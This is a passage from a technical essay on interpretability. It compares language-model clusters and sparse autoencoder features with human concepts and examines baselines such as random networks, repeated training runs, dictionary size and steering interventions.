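People can also name a group without agreeing with its boundaries. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". People could easily label it "feminine roles", but few would include another of its members, "housekeeping", which came from a sentence praising welfare staff for uncovering an error.

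### Categories and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They ran k-means on each model's vectors for the items, with as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured the agreement by adjusted mutual information. A standard version is

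$$\text{AMI}(U,V) = \frac{I(U;V) - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(U)+H(V)\big) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

where $U$ is the model's clusters, $V$ the human categories, and $I(U;V)$ the information they share. $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average amount they would share if someone shuffled the items at random while keeping the group sizes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives about 0. Unlike the 90% rule, this measure also penalises splitting a category into many clusters.

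The four passages show how much the score depends on the labels. There are three ways to divide them into pairs, so a random one shares 1 bit with the labels a third of the time and otherwise shares nothing, and $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is 1/3. If readers label the passages by setting, grouping by setting scores 1, while grouping by act scores

$$\frac{0 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} = -0.5$$

The diagonals also score −0.5. So when the labels are for setting, a perfect grouping by act does no better than a useless one. If readers label by act instead, the scores of setting and act swap.

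The average score was about 0.45 using the models' input embeddings alone, where each word has a fixed vector, and about 0.55 using each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, two early methods for word embeddings, did about as well as modern models at their best layers. This is less surprising given that a category like birds is both a kind of thing and a subject, so an embedding that represents only topics would probably put robins and sparrows together too.

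Matching human judgments of typicality is harder. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues ranked items by the cosine similarity between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name, then compared that ranking with people's. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and about 0.25 to 0.40 for models trained mainly to produce representations, including word2vec and GloVe. It was below 0.15 for most models trained to generate text. The layers that were best at separating categories matched people's typicality rankings less closely than the input embeddings did.

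This is evidence that the models' geometry doesn't match human prototypes, but comparing items with the category's name isn't an ideal test. Prototype theory is about closeness to the average bird, and the vector for the word "bird" may not be at that average. A topic cluster could also match human typicality judgments fairly well if writers mention typical birds near the word "bird" more often than unusual ones.

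### Compression and nuance

Shani and colleagues' most striking claim is that language models compress their categories more efficiently than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a grouping $C$ of items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar{e}_c\|^2$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of item $i$ and $\bar{e}_c$ the average vector of its group. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, so it is lower when groups are large. The second is the average squared distance from the centre of the group. With $\beta = 1$, the models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories for every number of clusters the researchers tried. They interpret this as a difference in strategy, in which models favour statistical compression while people keep "inefficient" categories that are useful for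 flexible reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the test favours k-means. K-means minimises the second term, and calculating that term requires vectors, which human categories don't have. Measuring human categories in a model's embedding compares a grouping fitted to those vectors with one that people made for other purposes.

The result depends on scale, as the k-means errors for the four passages did. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, $\mathcal{L}$ is 5 for grouping by setting and 10 for grouping by act, so people who group by act seem inefficient. Doubling the second coordinate raises the score for setting to 17 and leaves the score for act at 10, so the same people seem efficient.

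The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest groups in these embeddings, but it gives less support to the claim that people and models have different strategies. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a lower $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't seem to make a model more or less capable.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with SAEs, using the overlap between the sets of active features for two words. In their main experiment, on the small model Gemma 3 270M, these sets recovered the human categories no better than the model's ordinary vectors did, even though SAE features are supposed to be interpretable. The correlations with typicality fluctuated around zero for most categories, and the overlaps resembled the model's own similarities more than people's.

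They also compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing any. Wide SAEs trained on artificial data behaved this way, but on real text, adding adjectives deactivated features that were active for the noun alone. So features that are readable individually may not combine into anything like a human concept.

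### Descriptions that predict activations

Another approach is to describe a unit in words and test whether the description is accurate. Feldhus and Kopf describe the most common version, which researchers first used in 2023 on the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads text that strongly activates a neuron and writes a description, such as "legal clauses".
2. A second language model, the simulator, gets the description and some other text, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token.
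3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. A low score can mean that the neuron has no consistent meaning, but it can also mean that the description is poor, that the simulator is weak, or that no short description exists. The method therefore can't distinguish a neuron that represents no concept from one whose concept is hard to put into words. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns.

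Topics do well on this test, as on the intruder test, because a model can easily recognise a passage about the sea. A topic can even be a successful label for a feature that responds to something narrower. Suppose that 2% of passages take place at sea and a feature is active on the half of these that contain dialogue. If we simplify activations to yes or no, the label "at sea" gets a correlation of

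$$\frac{0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} \approx 0.70$$

although it is wrong about half of the sea passages. If 40% of all passages contain dialogue, the label "dialogue" gets only 0.12. The feature depends equally on both properties, but the score favours the rarer one, which here is the subject.

### Recurring differences

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*, look for concepts in the differences between items. They contrast this with SAEs, which try to reconstruct everything in a network's activity and which they compare to the classical view of a concept as a universal essence. They take the alternative from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, whose *Difference and Repetition* (1968) derives concepts from differences. Their method is simple:

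1. Pair up the data at random, using each item once on each side, and subtract one activity vector from the other.
2. Run k-means on the differences, with a chosen number of clusters.
3. Use the centre of each cluster as a concept direction.

For the four passages, going from a house to a ship gives the difference $(2a, 0)$ for both the farewells and the quarrels, and going from a quarrel to a farewell gives $(0, 2b)$ in both settings. The diagonal differences, $(2a, 2b)$ and $(2a, -2b)$, occur once each. Only the change of setting and the change of act therefore recur, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Clustering the passages themselves would force a choice between setting and act.

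In a larger collection, most random pairs differ in both setting and act. With 10 equally common settings and 10 equally common acts, 81% of pairs do. But there are 8,100 ways to change both and only 90 ways to change just the setting, so each change of setting alone still occurs ten times as often as each particular combination. Whether k-means finds the changes that involve only the setting or only the act also depends on the number of clusters and the scale of the vectors.

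Cornet and colleagues justify the method through linear discriminant analysis, a supervised technique that finds the direction that best separates two labelled classes (it shares its initials with the topic model but is unrelated). For class means $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and covariances $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, that direction is

$$c \propto (\Sigma_A + \Sigma_B)^{-1}(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

If both classes spread equally in all directions, the inverse matrix only rescales the vector, and $c$ points along the difference between the means. Each pair of items is then a rough guess at two classes.

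They tested the method on images, text and audio, with five main models and some further tests on Pythia-70M. The data had 874 labelled attributes, such as the artist of a painting or the grammatical role of a word. For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on every concept direction separately and recorded the lowest loss. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Supervised | Differences | Top-k SAE |
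|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, artist of a painting | 0.0084 | 0.0119 | 0.0125 |
| DINOv2, object in a photograph | 0.0044 | 0.0055 | 0.0096 |
| DeBERTa, named entities | 0.0429 | 0.0665 | 0.0839 |
| DeBERTa, sentiment of film reviews | 0.6394 | 0.6849 | 0.6858 |
| BART, named entities | 0.6326 | 0.2148 | 0.3478 |
| Audio transformer, type of sound | 0.0164 | 0.0164 | 0.0169 |

The method had the lowest loss of the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. The supervised baseline beat it on 15 tasks, tied on one and lost on four. Some of the method's advantages over SAEs are tiny. On film reviews, neither the method nor the SAEs found a single direction that predicts sentiment much better than guessing, which would give a loss of 0.693 if positive and negative reviews are equally common.

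The researchers also measured diversity and consistency. The method gives less weight to differences that are close to zero for most of the data and very large for a few items, because these lead k-means to return many near-duplicates. On paintings, this weighting raised the effective number of independent directions from 18 to 124, compared with 96 for the Top-k SAE. But the highest cosine between the method's directions was 0.57, compared with 0.29 for the Top-k SAE, so by that measure they were more redundant. Across random seeds, correlations between the method's matching concepts ranged from 0.59 to 1.0. They were higher than the Top-k SAE's in seven of nine comparisons, but the standard SAE was more consistent in five.

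These are good results for such a simple method, but they don't show that concepts are differences in Deleuze's sense. They also don't test machine concepts, because a direction gets credit only for matching a human label. Cornet and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful concept without a label would score badly. The paintings have 167 labels for artist, style and genre, and only the best direction for each label counts, so at most 167 of the 6,144 directions affect the score.

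### Whether nameable means real

Some groups that people can name are not real concepts of the model's, and some that nobody can name are real concepts rather than noise.

Anyone can sort passages by whether they have an even number of words, but there is little reason to think a language model uses this grouping. Unsupervised methods may also return groups the model doesn't use, and Barez and colleagues warn that many SAE features may be illusory or have no causal role in the network. Researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out, because a clear label doesn't show that the network uses it.

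The best-known evidence for groups that a model uses but nobody can name is probably weaker than it seems. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the language model Gemma and trained only the word's embedding, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

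Brevity is an ordinary human concept, even when the word that triggers it is surprising. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't expect it to mean "brief". A better example of a concept without a human match, from the same paper, is a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability. We can describe this group exactly, but a reader would find it very hard to tell which answers belong to it. Describing a concept and recognising its members are therefore separate requirements.

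The chess concepts are stronger evidence because they had no name when AlphaZero learned them. Image networks may provide another case. Changes to an image that are too small for people to see can change a network's answer, and Räz notes that the patterns behind these errors may be useful for prediction. If such a pattern recurs in new images and helps the network classify them correctly, it meets the working definition of a concept, even though people can't see it.

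A concept therefore doesn't need a human name, but names are useful for checking what a feature does. If a feature has no name, researchers can show people examples and test whether they sort new cases correctly, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's play. If people can't, another program may still predict the feature's activity on new data. These tests are also fairer to roles than asking for a short label, because subjects such as ice hockey usually have a name, while the role two scenes share in their stories may take a paragraph to explain.

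## Ruling out artefacts with random networks, repeated runs and interventions

Testing a feature on new cases is informative only if a feature that stands for nothing would do worse. We can write this as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the network learned a concept})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{it didn't})}$$

If the ratio is close to 1, the score isn't evidence either way. A null baseline estimates the ratio's denominator by running the same procedure in a case where the network can't have learned the concept.

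The choice of baseline matters a lot. For example, annotators found patterns in the lists for BERT's neurons almost six times as often as in lists of random sentences, but no more often than in lists for random directions.

### Autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions randomised to remove what the models had learned. One language model wrote a label for each feature. A judge model then used the label to decide whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correct highlighting above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

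| Version of Pythia-6.9B | What remains of the original | Label scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | Well above guessing |
| Random weights, original token vectors | The vector for each token | Overlap with the trained model |
| All weights random | Only the typical size of the weights | Overlap with the trained model |
| Start of training | Nothing learned | Overlap with the trained model |
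| Trained, but with a new random vector every time a token occurs | The weights, without any link between a token and its vector | Close to guessing |

Some features of the random networks had almost perfect scores. A feature for the word "vegetables" scored 0.96 in a network with random weights. In a network at the start of training, a feature labelled as the token "old" indicating age scored 0.97. Its examples include "Bartholdy" and "Euromold", so the judge could do well by looking for the letters "old", whether or not the word had anything to do with age.

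Random networks can produce such features because they preserve much of the structure of their input. Suppose each input vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still recover $z$. Real networks do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to preserve this structure and perhaps strengthen it.

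The variety of tokens that activated a feature did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Heap and colleagues measured this variety by the entropy of the tokens' shares of the feature's total activation, which is zero if a single token accounts for all of it, as with "vegetables". In trained networks, the entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and a good label. In random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor labels.

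Heap and colleagues conclude that label scores are useful but insufficient, and they explicitly don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists their result under "spurious features", which seems too harsh, because a random network does preserve information about which word it received, and the SAE may be describing that correctly. The result also doesn't hold everywhere. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small Pythia models, and earlier studies found clear differences for one-layer language models and networks trained on chess.

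### What the text contributes

If a random network gives the same feature, the feature probably reflects the text. This doesn't count against topics, because LDA finds them in word counts without any neural network. In fact, random vectors are enough to preserve the word counts. Give every word $w$ a random vector $r_w$ of length 1, and represent a passage by $v = \sum_w n_w r_w$, where $n_w$ is how often the word occurs. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so for two passages

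$$v \cdot v' \approx \sum_w n_w n'_w$$

which is what we would get from comparing the counts directly. In the Wikipedia example, "cherry" and "information" had a cosine of 0.018. With a random 1,000-dimensional vector for each of the three context words, it would be 0.018 give or take about 0.03, and the cosine of "digital" and "information" would stay close to 0.996. K-means on such vectors could therefore group ship passages by their vocabulary although nothing has learned what a ship is.

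However, most of the random-network features in Heap and colleagues' examples are narrower than topics. One feature for "trainers" responded to tennis coaches, sports shoes and simulation equipment. These share a word but not a subject, so a topic model would probably separate them.

Whether a topic needs to beat a random network depends on what it is used for. A topic that is visible in word counts can help describe what a library contains, but it isn't evidence of what a language model has learned.

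### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. Some experiments froze the encoder, which decides when each feature is active, at random values. Others froze the dictionary, or let its directions move only slightly from a random start. These are results for the small model Gemma 2 2B:

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Predicting a label from one feature | Editing facts |
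|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The labels to predict included professions, languages and news topics, and random guessing would score 0.5. On a separate test of how well descriptions predict activations, the version near its random start scored 0.88 and the trained version scored 0.90.

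The paper overstates the case when it says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at predicting labels in 21 and at editing in 20. Still, the differences are small, given that the baselines' features are partly random.

Training can also move features towards real concepts in the version kept near its random start. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point $r$. If $f$ is the direction of a real concept at right angles to $r$, training can move the feature to $0.8r + 0.6f$, which satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. According to the paper's calculations, a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept, but a feature can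 be useful at a lower cosine.

All of these SAEs receive vectors from a trained language model, so the experiment tests what the SAE adds. If a random direction predicts professions, that may be because the language model represents them.

### Repeating the training

Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of features recurred in a large SAE depends on a fairly strict rule. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both the encoder and dictionary comparisons, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. In smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of features met this standard across two runs. With nine runs, about 35% of each SAE's features had no partner in any other SAE.

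Some features were interpretable even though they had no close match in the other run. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.87, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. Any single run therefore probably misses some features that a reader would accept as meaningful.

Agreement between runs depends on the SAE's design. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and they also found more agreement between SAEs trained with that penalty than between Top-k SAEs. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

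With only two runs, we can't tell a feature that almost always appears from one that appears half the time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 Top-k SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, with only their random starting values changed. A feature counted as recurring if another run had a dictionary direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. By this looser rule, 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. Features recurred more consistently in SAEs with a sparsity penalty, where the corresponding figures were 81% and 0.3%, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the Top-k SAEs.

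Removing the stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the labels for unstable features, such as one for words starting with "Tor", but in 11% of the labels for stable ones. One stable feature was for technical terms about servers, so a stable feature can still represent a topic.

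When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. Repeated runs can therefore expose a problem that label scores don't show. The share may have fallen because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features. If most features respond to single tokens, different runs may learn features for different tokens.

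### What instability means

An unstable feature may still reflect real structure. Suppose part of the network's activity varies within a plane. Two axes can describe every point in the plane, and they work just as well if we rotate them, so two SAEs might find the same plane but none of the same directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a common plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same part of the space. The researchers concede that these results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

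If features change between repeated runs, that is evidence against treating one run's features as the network's basic units, but weaker evidence that the information they contain is an artefact. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

Recurrence isn't conclusive either, because the rule above can match different concepts. It accepts a cosine of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees. If setting and act have equal weight in the four passages, the direction for the ship farewell has a cosine of 0.707 with both "ship" and "farewell", so it would count as the same feature as either of them. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, such a match is far too close to be chance, even though the concepts differ.

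A practical response is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from different runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the most stable ones. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary SAE, and its average label score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary SAE.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

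Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, to test whether SAEs of different sizes find the same units. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE seems to have missed some information rather than just representing it more coarsely.

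Larger SAEs also combine things that smaller ones represent separately. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features and activate two for a blue square. A large one can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. Similarly, 10 settings and 10 acts, such as farewells, need 20 separate features or 100 combined ones. An SAE with 100 features available may therefore split farewells by setting and have no feature for farewells in general.

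To see whether this happens, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. The second SAE expressed each of the 49,152 directions in that dictionary as a combination of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. The combination for the Albert Einstein feature included science, famous people, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

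The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for the larger features. They may not be the basic units, since another dictionary might divide them again. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task. That is reasonable when an SAE is used as a tool, but it means that the number of concepts in a network can't simply be the number of features in its SAE.

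### Changing what the model writes

A feature can recur in every run and still have no effect on the network. Researchers test for an effect by changing the feature and checking whether the network's behaviour changes in the way its label implies.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) turned this into a large benchmark, *AxBench*. They took 500 labels of SAE features for each of four places in two Gemma 2 models, and had another model write texts with and without each concept. In the detection task, a method had to recognise which new texts contained the concept. The tests included difficult cases, such as a related word used in a different sense.

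For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

so two perfect scores and one of 1 give 1.5, and a zero anywhere gives 0. Pushing too gently loses the concept, while pushing too hard loses the fluency. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

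Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. SAEs did worse than a very simple baseline at both detection and steering. This baseline, the difference in means, is the average vector for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it:

$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

To detect the concept, one multiplies a new vector by $w$, which also serves as the steering direction.

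The comparison isn't quite equal, because the difference in means used 144 labelled examples per concept and the SAEs used none. But Wu and colleagues generated those examples for less than a cent per concept, so the advantage of not needing labels is small when one already knows what to look for. The benchmark also tests a feature and its label together. If the label is wrong, the SAE gets a bad score because the feature steers towards something other than what the label describes.

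Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that this was a large part of the problem. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. This is good evidence that SAE dictionaries contain useful directions for steering. It is less useful to someone who wants an unsupervised method to find the concepts, because supervision helped find them here.

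### Why detecting and steering differ

A label usually comes from the inputs that activate a feature, but those inputs don't determine how the feature affects the output. Suppose a farewell in the input changes a network's vector by 1 along direction $x$ and by 3 along direction $y$, with equal noise in both, and later layers use only $x$. Then $y$ has three times the signal-to-noise ratio of $x$, so it is the better detector, but adding any amount of $y$ leaves the output unchanged. Adding the difference in means, $(1, 3)$, does change the output because it includes $x$. An SAE might put $x$ and $y$ in separate features, and a researcher who picked the better detector would then get the feature that has no effect on the output.

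In SAEs, detection and steering can also differ because detection uses the encoder and steering uses the dictionary. In the table of partly random SAEs, freezing the dictionary barely affected prediction but lowered the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55. The editing test replaces the features of "Paris" with some of those of "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves other facts. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so 0.55 is close to no effect.

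This also explains an odd result at a later layer of the same model, where trained and partly random SAEs all scored between 0.49 and 0.51. They apparently matched only because none of the edits had much effect.

The requirement that steering leave other things unchanged is more useful for telling acts from settings. A feature that adds a farewell but also moves the scene to a harbour would pass a steering test that only checks for farewells. A stricter test would start with a quarrel in a country house and require a farewell in the same house. A feature for the sea would fail this test, even though it can steer well towards the sea.

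### New cases and new combinations

Choosing the best of many features creates another kind of artefact. Suppose each of 73,728 features has a 50% chance of giving the right answer on any passage. On 100 passages, the best feature will be right about 72% of the time by luck, and on 1,000 passages about 57%. On passages not used to choose it, its accuracy should fall to 50%.

Testing a direction on new passages doesn't rule out every accident, though. A random direction in a trained network may really correlate with a concept, and it will then keep working on new text. Ruling that out requires comparing the direction with random ones.

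The new cases also need to combine features differently from the known examples. If every known example is either a farewell on a ship or a quarrel in a house, a detector for the sea will look like a perfect detector of farewells. It will stay perfect on more examples of the same two kinds, but it will misclassify every farewell in a house and every quarrel on a ship. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that separating the observed examples may be enough for classification but not for discovering new concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites several studies in which SAEs generalised poorly to other tasks or settings.

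The tests exclude different mistakes, and a topic cluster can pass most of them:

| Test | What it excludes | Would a topic cluster pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Null baseline | Patterns that appear without the learning in question | Against a random network, probably not if word counts alone reveal the topic |
| Repeated runs | Accidents of the random start and, if the size varies too, of the dictionary size | Usually |
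| Held-out transfer | Patterns that hold only in the examples used to find or label them | Yes on similar new texts, but not as "farewell" when settings and acts occur in new combinations |
| Intervention | Features that the network doesn't use | Often for its own label, but not as "farewell" if the setting has to stay the same |
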